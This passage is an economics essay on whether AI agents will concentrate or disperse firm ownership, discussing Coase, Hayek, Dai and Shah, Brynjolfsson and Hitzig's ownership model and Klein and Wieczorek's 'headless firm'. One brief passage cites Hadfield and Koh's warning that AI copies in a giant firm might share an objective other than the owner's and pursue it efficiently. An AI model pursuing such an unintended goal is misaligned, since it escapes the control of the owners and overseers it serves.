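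Combining several agents or model calls can raise scores, but it often takes much more money, computing or energy. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to reconstruct a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not read. Teams of only strong models beat single agents but cost 3 to 7 times as much, and most teams took longer to finish. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues tested three ways of combining several calls to a model, such as having two copies debate before a third judges. Averaged over five models, the best gain on any subject was 4.6 percentage points, with roughly two to four times as much text processing, and harder problems did not clearly benefit more. On five software-engineering tasks in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), multi-agent set-ups used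 6.36 times as much energy as the simplest use of a model. Only one of the 66 configurations with the best trade-offs between accuracy, energy and time used multiple agents.

Shah's point about communication also applies to identical copies. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) built teams entirely from one model and found that performance rose as copies were added, peaked and then fell. The amount of text they processed grew with the square of the number of copies, as one would expect if every copy reads what all the others write. At that rate, going from 10 copies to 100 multiplies the amount of text by 100. An orchestrating system for 100 pump factories could not have every copy communicate with every other. It would need something like departments that exchange summaries, which would lose some of the detail.

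None of these tests involved running a factory, where a wrong move can break a machine. Every member of a team also had the same objective, so the tests do not measure how much Dai's shared values would save.

### General models, separate decision-makers

Drexler was wrong about how specialised the models themselves would be. He wrote in his 2019 report that "generality is a challenge, not a default", and doubted that one network design would be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. By 2026 a general-purpose model can translate a pump manual, write the code for a stock database and suggest why a motor is overheating. Leins and colleagues gave the same five models chess puzzles, programming problems and competition mathematics, with no specialised program for any of these tasks. The critics who expected services with similar abilities to merge were right about this.

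Drexler's account of how people would use AI has held up better. A business typically gives an instance of a general model a particular job and access to certain records and tools. The supplier trains the model in one place and rents out copies for use elsewhere, roughly as Drexler separated development from use. When a factory needs a new program, a general model can write it, which is a simple form of Drexler's service of developing new services.

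Specialisation has also survived where it saves money. In *Delegent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manages each coding task but passes the easy parts to a much smaller model. This cut the large model's cost to a third without reducing the number of tasks solved. The total cost, including the small model at market prices, was 38 per cent of the original. Cheap narrow services work well here under a general coordinator, a mixture of what Drexler and the critics predicted.

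A single agent can also take on specialist roles by loading a set of instructions, called a skill, for each role. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that such an agent performs nearly as well as a team of agents while processing far less text. The approach fails when the library of skills becomes too large, especially when the skills are too similar to tell apart. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps, which supports Hanson's view that broad systems need internal structure.

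Hanson expected many suppliers, and this has proved only partly right. One model now does work that a buyer might once have divided among dozens of software firms. But several companies compete to supply such models, and the five models that Leins and colleagues tested each came from a different developer.

Gwern's forecast has come true most fully in software, where agents now rewrite large programs under an engineer's supervision. Elsewhere tools are still more common, and most American firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks. But a tool can also end up directing work while a person is formally in charge. Gwern describes drivers who obey a navigation system as its appendages, and a manager who accepts every schedule the software proposes is in much the same position.

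Many firms can use the same general model and still make separate decisions. If 100 pump factories each use three copies of one model, for purchasing, scheduling and maintenance, the 300 copies follow 100 different owners' plans. The purchasing copy in one factory has no access to the next factory's stock records and no instructions to take them into account. This separation depends on how the supplier and the owners set up the copies, and they can change it without a more capable model. If the supplier adds a feature that lets the 100 purchasing copies pool their stock records and place joint orders, and the owners switch it on because it saves 3 per cent on bearings, a single calculation then determines which factories get bearings in a shortage.

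## Does AI remove the limits on how large a firm can grow?

A shared ordering system would leave the 100 pump factories with separate owners. On Coase's account, whether those owners would merge depends on whether organising work inside one firm costs less than using the market. AI could lower both costs, but the arguments for much larger firms start with its effects inside the firm.

### Staff who all want the same thing

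Size already has advantages. A large firm spreads the cost of a design over more units, and a merger between a monopoly supplier and its monopoly customer can lower prices as well as raise profits. Suppose one company makes all the bearings for a certain pump, at a cost of $20 each, and another turns each bearing into a pump at no further cost. Daily sales are 100 minus the pump's price in dollars. The bearing maker maximises its profit by charging $60, the pump maker then does best by charging $80, and 20 customers a day buy a pump. If the two companies merge, the combined firm gets its bearings at the $20 cost, and its best price for the pump is $60. Sales double to 40 a day, and total daily profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600.

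Firms nevertheless stop growing, according to Dai, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost arises because people want different things. A plant manager who needs 500 bearings asks for 800 because head office always cuts requests, and head office cuts them because managers always ask for too much. Copies of one AGI, all aligned with the chief executive, could report that they need 500. A company staffed by such copies would save most of what firms now lose to monitoring, bluffing and office politics, so it could keep growing and benefiting from economies of scale. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control a whole economy, and thought some governments might nationalise everything to try it.

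Shah objected that even loyal copies would have to explain a complicated plan to each other. Dai replied that a merged company does not need a single detailed plan. It could use what Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. The bearing division, for example, would run itself but sell to the pump division at cost. If that works, the difficulty of communicating limits how much head office can direct without limiting how much it can own.

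Shah saw a disadvantage in this too. Divisions of one company survive or fail together, so their survival doesn't show who is good at making bearings, as it would if they were separate companies. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so that head office could close one that lost money. Shah replied that if the bearing division had become the only bearing maker, there might be nobody to replace it, but guessed that the disadvantage would be small.

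They disagreed more about the law. Shah expected antitrust rules to keep companies from growing without limit, since monopolies often want to merge already and the law prevents it. Dai thought the rules might not cover a merger between, say, the only pump maker and the only lift maker, because the two do not compete. Neither claimed to know this area of law well. Dai also expected the rules to weaken, because countries restrict monopolies partly for being inefficient, and if AI removed the inefficiency, a country that kept the restrictions would grow more slowly than its rivals. Shah doubted that this pressure resembles natural selection, because a country with a less efficient economy does not disappear, and its voters may care about things other than efficiency. Dai accepted that political resistance to concentrated power would last in some places, but thought those places would lose influence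 over the long-run future.

The outcome therefore depends largely on how many states would give up dispersed ownership for faster growth. Dai recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake theirs, but conceded that the episode is also a reason to be wary of forecasting from theory.

### Copying a good manager

In Dai's argument, the copies have common aims. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, adds that they could pool their skills and experience. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and learns about most of their work from filtered reports. Patel imagines AI copies of Pichai replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, under a central "mega-Sundar" that keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. If a copy at one pump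 factory discovered that a sealant cracks in cold weather, the copies at the other 99 factories could know the same day.

Patel quotes Gwern's observation that an excellent company cannot clone itself and take over every other market, because corporations consist of people, who are not interchangeable. An automated company could copy a whole team that had worked well, and its main expense would be computing. Patel suggests it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar's decisions alone.

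Patel gives this picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and parts of it go well beyond present evidence. Patel assumes almost no miscommunication between copies, but in tests of AI agents working together, teams lost information at handovers, and adding identical copies eventually made results worse. However, those agents exchanged text, while Patel imagines copies that exchange their internal representations directly.

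Patel does not think one giant firm will inevitably absorb the economy. Planning inside a firm can be more efficient than a market for a while, but the firm needs profits and losses to show when its plans have drifted from what customers want. There would also be a principal-agent problem between shareholders and AI managers. The managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know roughly nothing, so the gap between ownership and control could be wider than it is now.

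### Two managers and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn the argument into a model of who should own what. For example, two pump factories might each have a manager, with a headquarters that can help both. Each manager can put effort into learning how the factory's machines and customers behave, but no contract can specify that effort. The three parties later bargain over the proceeds, so managers make an effort only to the extent that it will increase their own share. Ownership matters because it determines what each party could do without the others.

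The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Imagine that the three parties join the business in a random order and that each receives whatever their arrival adds. Six orders are possible:

- In two of them, the manager arrives last, and the manager's effort pays off in the complete business (weight 1/3).
- In one, the manager arrives second, straight after headquarters (weight 1/6).
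- In the other three, headquarters comes after the manager, who can earn only what is possible alone (weight 1/2).

Two numbers then determine the answer. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when the same management directs both factories instead of only one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the effort's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager who owns the factory could get without headquarters.

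Suppose that a month spent learning a factory's quirks is worth $60,000 when one manager works with headquarters and one factory, and that α is 0.2, so the same month is worth $12,000 to a manager working alone. If the managers own the factories, each can expect a sixth of $60,000 plus half of $12,000, which makes $16,000. If headquarters owns both factories, a manager alone has no factory and earns nothing. But a manager who joins headquarters now finds two factories there, so the expected reward is a sixth of $60,000 × λ, or $10,000 × λ. Managers therefore work harder under central ownership if λ is above 1.6. (The payoff from the complete business is the same either way and drops out.) In general, the condition is

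λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has to invest, for instance in scheduling software, and owning the factories never weakens its incentive to do so. So when λ passes the threshold, everyone invests more under central ownership and the whole business earns more.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can run a factory without its manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's objection by supposing that a factory is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. If headquarters owns both factories and only the first manager is present, the second factory stands idle and there is nothing to coordinate. Central ownership then gives headquarters no extra incentive, while each manager loses the $6,000 that came from being able to work alone, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

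AI matters in the model because it can make such knowledge transferable. It can search a factory's old maintenance records, learn from recordings to recognise the sound of a worn bearing as a foreman does, and find patterns in sensor data that no foreman noticed. If all this knowledge can move to headquarters along with the factory, the first condition applies again, and a large enough λ favours central ownership.

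### One headquarters and 100 factories

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it receives. In the larger version of the model there are N factories, and headquarters can process information about only K of them in time to act on it. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With N = 100 and α = 0.2, the second bracket comes to about 1.2. The middle column below gives the resulting thresholds. The formula heavily penalises an overloaded headquarters, because it assigns no value to a centrally owned factory outside the K when its manager and headquarters work together. The last column shows the results if such factories keep their ordinary value.

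| Factories headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed | λ must exceed, if the other factories keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

To be sure of justifying central ownership of all 100 factories, a headquarters that can keep track of only 10 would have to make managers' effort 12 times as valuable, while one that can keep track of all 100 would have to make it only 1.2 times as valuable. The second threshold is lower than the 1.6 for two factories because 3α shrinks to little more than α as the number of managers grows. Most of the fall in the table comes from K, so if the model is right, better information processing could justify central ownership even if the factories had no more to gain from coordination than before.

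Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is quickly raising K, the number of factories that headquarters can handle. Some estimates put conscious human reasoning at only 60 bits a second, while by 2025 AI models could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once. But a system that can read 1,000 pages doesn't necessarily keep track of what is in them, and agents tend to make more mistakes as their records grow. K should therefore count only the factories that headquarters can handle reliably.

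### How far to trust the thresholds

Both conditions are sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary, so either arrangement could be better below the threshold. With two factories, an α of 0.2 and a λ of 1.5, for example, headquarters might still be the better owner if its own investment mattered far more than the managers' did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't give figures for λ or α in any real industry, so their model shows the direction of AI's effect but not how close any industry is to the threshold.

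More seriously, the model doesn't let managers deal directly with each other. Two neighbouring factories that lend each other bearings would need a headquarters to coordinate it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend central hubs on the grounds that 100 separate factories would need 9,900 links with one another (counting each direction separately), but only 100 links with a hub. A hub can also punish a cheat by cutting off its access to the whole network. Having fewer links matters less if AI makes each one easy to set up and maintain.

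The larger version also leaves out partial groups, since headquarters works either with one manager or with everybody. Suppose 60 independent owners could subscribe to a scheduling service while 40 stayed out. The 60 would get much of the coordination gain without selling their factories, so the λ needed to guarantee that central ownership was better would be higher than the table shows. The model combines two of the four layers here, direction and ownership, so a benefit from joint direction counts as a reason for joint ownership.

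The managers in the model are also like humans in that they learn only if they expect a reward. Dai's copies would not need a reward, so replacing the managers with them would remove the main advantage of local ownership in the model, leaving only the difficulty of moving and processing knowledge.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the model, Goldfarb asks whether AI would move knowledge into headquarters or out of it. In a restaurant chain, much of the unwritten skill in marketing and supply is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI can copy that skill, the restaurant may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but expect headquarters to keep its advantage where assets depend heavily on each other.

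Goldfarb also has doubts about extending the model to whole economies, and the mathematics supports them. The model takes a set of assets as given and works out who should own them. It treats every combination of assets as bringing the same gain, so adding a bakery to 100 pump factories would be as useful as adding a bearing plant. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call this assumption of symmetry "quite strong". An economy contains millions of assets that have little to do with each other, and for most pairs λ is presumably close to 1.

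Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions that could survive even very capable AI. One is signal delay. A message to a headquarters 1,000 kilometres away and back takes at least 10 milliseconds by optical fibre, which may be too slow for stopping a robot arm but makes no difference to next week's schedule, so split-second control stays local while planning can move to the centre. People also still have an advantage in rare situations, where there is little training data, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to shrink. Contracts between AI agents would be incomplete, like human ones, so a local agent may need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Finally, the law can forbid mergers, prevent data from being pooled or require a licensed person to make a decision, and people may want a human judge or pilot even where the law doesn't require one.

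Even so, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find that the early evidence, much of it from retail chains, largely fits these predictions.

### Could a firm that owned everything know what anything was worth?

Patel's point about profits and losses, and Shah's about a division with no rivals, have a long history in economics. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate resources rationally, which began the socialist calculation debate. *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (Klein, 1996) stresses that his argument was mainly about how to compare different uses of resources, not about lazy or dishonest staff. For example, a pump housing can be bronze or steel, and which wastes less depends on what else people could make with the metal, the furnace and the workers' time.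 When separate owners trade these things, their prices allow a comparison. If one owner has all the metal and all the furnaces, nobody trades them and they have no prices. Perfectly loyal copies of an AGI would face the same problem as human officials.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of steel when it ran short and lowering it when stocks built up. In 1965 he thought this method was out of date, and proposed to "put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer". Hayek objected that nobody has the data for these equations in one place, but this objection is weaker to the extent that AI makes local knowledge transferable.

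The AI company Thinking Machines took Hayek's side in July 2026. It described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and said that centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty as central planning, in a statement DBx (2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal. The fact that knowledge is tacit is a weaker argument against centralisation than it used to be. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* concedes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once gave driving as an example of knowledge nobody can put into words, and that cars now drive themselves. The essay replies that judging a borrower's honesty is a different kind of task from steering. That may be true, but people once thought machines couldn't drive either.

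A better argument is that some economic knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows the example of a can of sparkling water. Few people could say what they would pay for one until they had walked five miles in the heat and seen the price. Davidson accepts that delegating to AI should not create an agency problem, but denies that AI can solve this knowledge problem, partly because it learns only from past data. That premise is less plausible now, but the argument does not need it, because even a very capable planner has to offer people the can to find out whether they will buy it.

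The Cosmos Institute essay describes how Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, although its surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, overruled the rest of the firm. He was right, which makes the story an awkward argument against central direction. It is a better argument for having many firms, because Sony would have borne the loss if Morita had been wrong, and another company might have tried the idea if he had given way. A single owner could also run many experiments, but copies of one AI would probably agree about which products were hopeless.

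Two more technical contributions leave the question open. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), a reply to Acemoglu, cites theorems from 1974 and 1982 which show that no system can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use. This was a strong argument when information was hard to send, but it matters less if AI makes sending it easy, because a system that needs 1,000 times as many messages might then be practical. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares centralised planning with planning by several centres in a computer experiment. But the experiment covers allocating resources under fixed production recipes, and the paper acknowledges that it does not yet include a common problem of discovery, which Hayek thought was the hardest part.

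The economist Murray Rothbard applied the calculation argument to firms in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. A pump company that owns one of ten bearing plants can compare its costs with the market price. If its own bearings cost $9 to make and others sell them for $8, it should buy them instead. If the company acquires all ten plants, it no longer has a market price for comparison and can't tell whether it makes bearings wastefully. Rothbard concluded that every capital good needs a market outside the firm, so "One Big Firm" could never own everything and still calculate.

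Davidson supports this with the example of General Motors, which had centralised its information in the 1920s but found in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. It had to set up dealer reporting and pay an outside firm for data on new registrations. But General Motors lacked sales data, which a modern carmaker can collect automatically, and better data would not have produced a price for something nobody traded.

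Most firms could grow a great deal before reaching Rothbard's limit. It applies when a firm owns the last independent maker of some capital good, and few firms are close to that point. Five giant companies that each made pumps, bearings and steel could still trade with one another and produce prices, though not very competitive ones. Even a country that put all its industry under one AGI, as Dai imagined, could look up prices abroad as long as other countries had markets. The calculation argument therefore gives reason to doubt that one firm could efficiently own everything, but little reason to doubt that firms could become 100 times larger.

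### Scale, scope and a sudden shift

AI can also encourage growth by lowering the cost of each extra unit as a firm produces more. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents generate training data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm copies the improvement to all of them. Human managers also learn from experience, but they cannot absorb unlimited data or be duplicated. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes a second advantage of size. A company with twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of its model, and can use the same extra computing power to train a better model, so that each copy produces more. If prices stay the same, output more than doubles.

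Both effects concern the AI itself, so a supplier that rents its model to 100 separately owned factories could benefit from both. They are stronger reasons for concentration among AI suppliers than among factory owners, unless firms keep their data to themselves and train their own agents. In that case, the firm with the most factories would have an advantage.

A firm's scope is the range of businesses it runs. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI could widen it in two ways. Skills may transfer between industries, so an AI agent that learns to schedule pump production could also schedule a bakery, and AI may reduce the cost of keeping unrelated skills in one firm. They cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. In the model, as organising costs fall and markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many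 specialists to a few large firms that operate across many industries.

A simpler example shows how gradual progress in AI can have a sudden effect. Suppose that merging any two specialist firms would save $5 million a year but add $8 million a year in coordination costs, and that AI cuts these costs by $1 million every year. For three years, no firms gain by merging. In the fourth year, coordination costs fall to $4 million, and every pair of firms has a reason to merge. Real firms differ, so the change would be less abrupt, but the lack of mergers in the first three years would still have been a poor guide to the fourth.

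Hadfield and Koh add that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Their case for larger firms depends on designers giving AI agents suitable objectives so that the agents do not shirk, but they warn in the same chapter that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising. If the copies in a giant firm shared the wrong goal, they could pursue it very efficiently because they would have no conflicts of interest. Dai's argument has the same weakness, since it shows that common goals make a large firm cheaper to run but not that those goals are the owner's.

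### Efficiency and power

Acemoglu's main objection in Project Syndicate would apply even if one AI could do all the calculations. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and Acemoglu argues that a failure to compute the right allocation was not the cause. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. Better information would have made this policy easier to carry out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model cannot capture this kind of danger because it measures only the total value of production.

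Shah reached a similar conclusion from Dai's argument. Shah was fairly relaxed about a government that used AGI to run the economy as long as voters could still remove it, but worried about one they could no longer control, perhaps because it won every election with AI-made propaganda. On this view, a firm's size matters less than whether anyone outside it can overrule its owner.

Acemoglu would rather keep the economy decentralised, and thinks this may now require regulation, although people have usually cited Hayek to oppose it. Merger law is the obvious tool for keeping ownership dispersed, but it does little to stop 100 independent owners from each deciding, for good reasons, to hand their scheduling to the same service.

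## Could AI instead make firms smaller?

Coase's reasoning also supports the opposite prediction. A firm keeps a job in-house when organising it costs less than buying it, so it will outsource more jobs if AI makes buying cheap enough. Suppose a pump factory makes its own shafts because finding a reliable machine shop, agreeing a price and inspecting each delivery would take a manager several days a month. If an AI agent could do all that for a few dollars, the factory might sell its lathes and buy its shafts. If it then also outsourced its castings, accounts and deliveries, it would become a small assembly business that buys from other small businesses. Ownership would be spread across more businesses, and each would direct its own work.

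### Agents that search and bargain

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, suggests that AI agents could do the work behind transaction costs, from learning prices to monitoring compliance, at very low marginal cost. This is because many transaction costs are labour costs, according to workshop slides by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025). An AI agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can bargain with many sellers at once and start more than a year ahead. A pump factory's agent could ask 40 machine shops for quotes on next year's shafts to save 1 per cent, which no manager would bother to do.

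Markets might also take over some of the allocation that managers do now. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a matching procedure from 1962. Suppose 100 pump factories want capacity at 40 machine shops. Each factory applies to its favourite shop, and each shop provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers and rejects the rest, which then apply to their next choice. When the rejections stop, no factory and shop would both prefer each other to their current partners. Every participant has to rank a long list of possible partners, which is too much work for most people but not for AI agents that have information about their owners' preferences.

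Shahidi and colleagues expect "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy, but despite their title, they do not predict whether firms will shrink or grow. Most of their chapter concerns consumers. (One of the five works for Amazon, though the chapter gives only the authors' own views.) They also describe how cheap AI agents could make markets work worse. Employers already receive floods of AI-written job applications, and a machine shop that received 5,000 requests for quotes a day would struggle to tell which were serious. It could charge for quotes, as the internet company Cloudflare lets websites charge AI agents for visits, but then searching for a supplier would no longer be nearly free.

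Sellers can also respond by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted. One workshop could also pose as 20, each vouching for the others, so buyers would need a way to verify who they were dealing with.

Some purchases are easier to delegate to AI agents than others. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, and an agent can easily get some of them wrong. For a pump factory, ordering standard bolts is like selling a house, while choosing a foundry is more like buying one. The factory probably buys its bolts from outside already, so delegating the easiest purchases to agents may not change the firm's size.

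### One standard instead of 4,950 links

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict that AI will make firms smaller, at least in some industries. In their "headless" firm, a manager describes what is needed in ordinary language, software turns the request into structured tasks, and competing AI services carry them out. They compare the arrangement to an hourglass, with many users at the top, many specialists at the bottom and a thin layer of common standards in between. They disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, which gives them a commercial interest in the prediction.

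Klein and Wieczorek divide the cost of coordination into three parts:

total cost = integration + verification + governance.

Integration means keeping everyone's systems compatible, and verification means checking the results. Governance covers audits and policy checks, which are assumed to cost the same per task however the suppliers connect, so it does not affect the comparison.

If n suppliers each connect directly to every other, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, or 4,950 for 100 suppliers. If they all follow one protocol, a common standard for exchanging requests and results, each connects once, so 100 suppliers need only 100 links. If each link costs $200 a year to maintain, integration would cost $990,000 a year with direct links and $20,000 with the protocol. Adding another supplier would require 100 new links without the protocol and one with it.

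Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used nearly the same arithmetic to argue for a central headquarters. But the saving comes from everybody connecting to a common hub, and that hub can be a published standard. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to have a hub, but it doesn't show that the hub should own the factories.

Many companies tried this from the 2000s, splitting their software into separate services that exchanged data in fixed formats, but the cost of keeping the services compatible often outweighed the benefits. For example, two services might both have a "delivery date" field, with one using it for the day the goods left the warehouse and the other for the day they arrived. Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to succeed where fixed formats failed, because a model can infer what each side means. A model can also infer the wrong meaning, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the goods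 arrive a week late.

### The cost of checking

Verification decides whether the model works. For a job that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write its cost as

b·k^γ + d·q·k².

The first term covers checks on each supplier's own work. The exponent γ (gamma) is low if the same tests work for many suppliers, and it equals 1 if the checking grows in proportion to the number of suppliers. The second term covers checks that the pieces fit together, which require comparing each supplier's work with every other's. The factor q can stand for the chance that a job needs such comparisons, and b and d set the cost of each kind of check.

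The table shows an invented case in which b is $10, d is $5 and γ is 0.5.

| Suppliers on the job (k) | Checking cost if no job needs comparisons (q = 0) | Average checking cost if one job in ten needs them (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20 | $28 |
| 16 | $40 | $168 |
| 64 | $80 | $2,128 |

In the middle column, 16 times as many suppliers cost only four times as much to check. The cost per supplier falls from $5 to $1.25, so a buyer can keep dividing the work among narrower specialists. If γ were 1, each extra supplier would add the same checking cost, and the buyer would stop adding suppliers once that cost exceeded what another specialist saved. The headless firm therefore depends on checking costs rising more slowly than the number of suppliers per task. In the last column, the cost per supplier rises from $7 to about $33, and a single firm that designs the pieces together could easily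 be cheaper.

Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 rather than deriving it, and they have not tested the model on data. They warn that the advantage disappears if q rises as more suppliers join. The actual condition seems stricter, because the cost rises steeply in the last column of the table even though q stays at 0.1. They expect the model to fit work that people can review or reverse, such as research and drafting, and to fail for safety-critical control systems and core financial ledgers.

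The model also works only if somebody has recorded how the work is done. Klein and Wieczorek note that most business processes exist only in habits, screens and people's memories. Hayek's local knowledge therefore hinders outsourcing as well as central direction. If a foreman cannot explain to head office how to tell when a shaft is about to crack, the factory can't write that into a contract with a machine shop either.

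### How work could become centralised again

Klein and Wieczorek identify four ways in which large organisations could return. In one, the owner of the protocol becomes a gatekeeper and charges for access. In another, the top of the hourglass fails because the software presents a different screen for every task. People never learn to use it, and directing many specialists becomes so tiring that one integrated product looks attractive.

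The other two concern liability. Klein and Wieczorek count the cost of an AI agent's action as its computing cost plus the chance of an error multiplied by the damage. Suppose an agent orders $2 million of castings and has a 0.1 per cent chance of specifying a useless alloy. The expected loss is $2,000, even if the computing costs 10 cents, and cheaper computing would not reduce it. A five-person supplier could not repay $2 million, so buyers may prefer a supplier that could. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which leave the work to AI agents and sell accountability for the result. Their main worry is that a protocol owner might also take on the liability, which would in effect make it a large integrated firm.

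Even if none of this happens, they predict a few massive "orchestrators" alongside many tiny specialists. The specialists would have many different owners, but a few orchestrators might still direct their work. Klein and Wieczorek compare the orchestrator to an auctioneer rather than a planner, and the comparison holds as long as a machine shop can turn down an order and find another. A shop that gets all its orders through one orchestrator is closer to a department of that orchestrator than to an independent firm.

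### What happened when companies adopted coordination software?

The best available evidence on how such software changes companies predates AI agents. Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, distinguish technology that helps managers supervise more people, such as monitoring software, from technology that helps colleagues coordinate directly, so that they need less supervision. Both should reduce the number of managers per employee, but only the second should reliably move decisions down to staff.

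The study tested only the second kind. It followed 3,017 listed American companies from 2010 to 2019 and used job advertisements to identify which had adopted Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen, programs in which teams plan and track work together. The main comparison covered 622 adopters and 941 similar non-adopters for up to four years before and after adoption. Managers' share of the workforce, about 25 per cent on average, fell by 0.8 percentage points among adopters relative to non-adopters, a reduction of 3.2 per cent. Adopters' advertisements for non-managers also used 5 per cent more words associated with making one's own decisions and listed 7 per cent more skills for working with colleagues.

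The adopters became flatter but not smaller. Relative to the comparison group, their non-managerial staff grew by about 20 per cent and their managers by about 4 per cent. Growing companies may be more likely to buy such software, and Gulati and colleagues say they can't be confident that adoption caused the changes. Still, there is no sign here that easier coordination among colleagues moves work out of the firm. If anything, it may let a firm add staff without adding as many managers, which supports the case that AI would make firms larger.

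AI could resemble either kind of technology. Gulati and colleagues suggest that if AI strengthens supervision, fewer managers could hold more power and workers would gain no autonomy. AI could also create more supervision, at least at first, if people have to check its output. The United Nations University describes a company design with no managers because an AI layer does the coordinating. Such a company would be extremely flat, but one system would direct all of it.

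Some firms run very large businesses with few employees. Klein and Wieczorek cite WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users in 2014, and the image-generation company Midjourney, with fewer than 40 employees and an estimated $200 million in revenue. But Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion, so its small workforce became part of a much larger company. Headcount is also a poor measure of how decentralised an industry is. If one company ran all 100 of an industry's automated pump factories with 50 employees, it would be tiny by headcount but would own the whole industry.

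Direct evidence about AI agents would need to show which tasks firms hand over and who performs them afterwards. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that there are not yet comparable global data on the tasks individual firms delegate to AI. American firms have also made little use of AI in sourcing, where Coase's argument would apply most directly, so a large change in outsourcing by early 2026 would have been surprising.

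### Why factories may differ from software

In the study by Gulati and colleagues, managers' share fell by about 1.3 percentage points in services but only 0.5 in manufacturing, where the result was also statistically weaker. Advertisements in services put clearly more emphasis on independent decisions after adoption, while those in manufacturing hardly changed.

Klein and Wieczorek also expect industries to diverge. They start from a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of management passes on only part of what the layer above intended. If each layer preserves 80 per cent, three layers preserve 51 per cent. If AI raises the figure for each layer to 95 per cent, a firm can have 13 layers and still preserve 51 per cent. Where production methods are stable, as in manufacturing and logistics, they expect this effect to dominate and firms to grow.

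In medicine, law and software, they argue, knowledge goes out of date too quickly for a large firm to keep up in every field. Suppose building a new export rule into a company's software costs $50,000. A specialist with 200 clients can spread that cost at $250 per client, while a company that does the work only for itself pays the full amount. This is a good reason to share the cost, but a company with 100 factories can share it among them, at $500 per factory. The specialist has a larger advantage when the company would otherwise have to track dozens of unrelated fields, each with its own experts and software.

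Heavy equipment creates another difficulty, which Williamson called asset specificity. Suppose a foundry spends $500,000 on moulds that fit only one customer's pump. Once the foundry has bought them, the customer can demand a lower price, because the moulds are worthless to anybody else. A foundry that foresees this will want a long contract or a merger before it buys the moulds. The problem begins after the customer has found a foundry, so AI's ability to find one in seconds doesn't solve it. A software supplier takes less of a risk, because a general-purpose AI model that checks invoices for one client can check them for another the next day.

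Physical parts also have to work together. A shaft can pass every test alone but vibrate when combined with a particular bearing and motor. Checking such combinations makes the second term in the checking formula large. A factory can also undo a bad software change more easily than it can recast 1,000 housings.

A pump company might therefore hand its accounts, legal work and some of its design to outside specialists while keeping its foundry and assembly line. Its office would be much smaller, but it would still own its physical production.

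### Searching for new technology

Coase's comparison takes the available technology as given. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* that dispersed control matters most when nobody knows which technology will work. Soviet planners could manage standardised production, but they did badly when computing changed quickly. By 1980, workers at Japanese carmakers were 17 per cent more productive than those at American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes, which became less useful once the most important innovations were in software. Frey credits American antitrust policy, including the break-up of the telephone company AT&T, with opening markets to the firms that built the internet economy.

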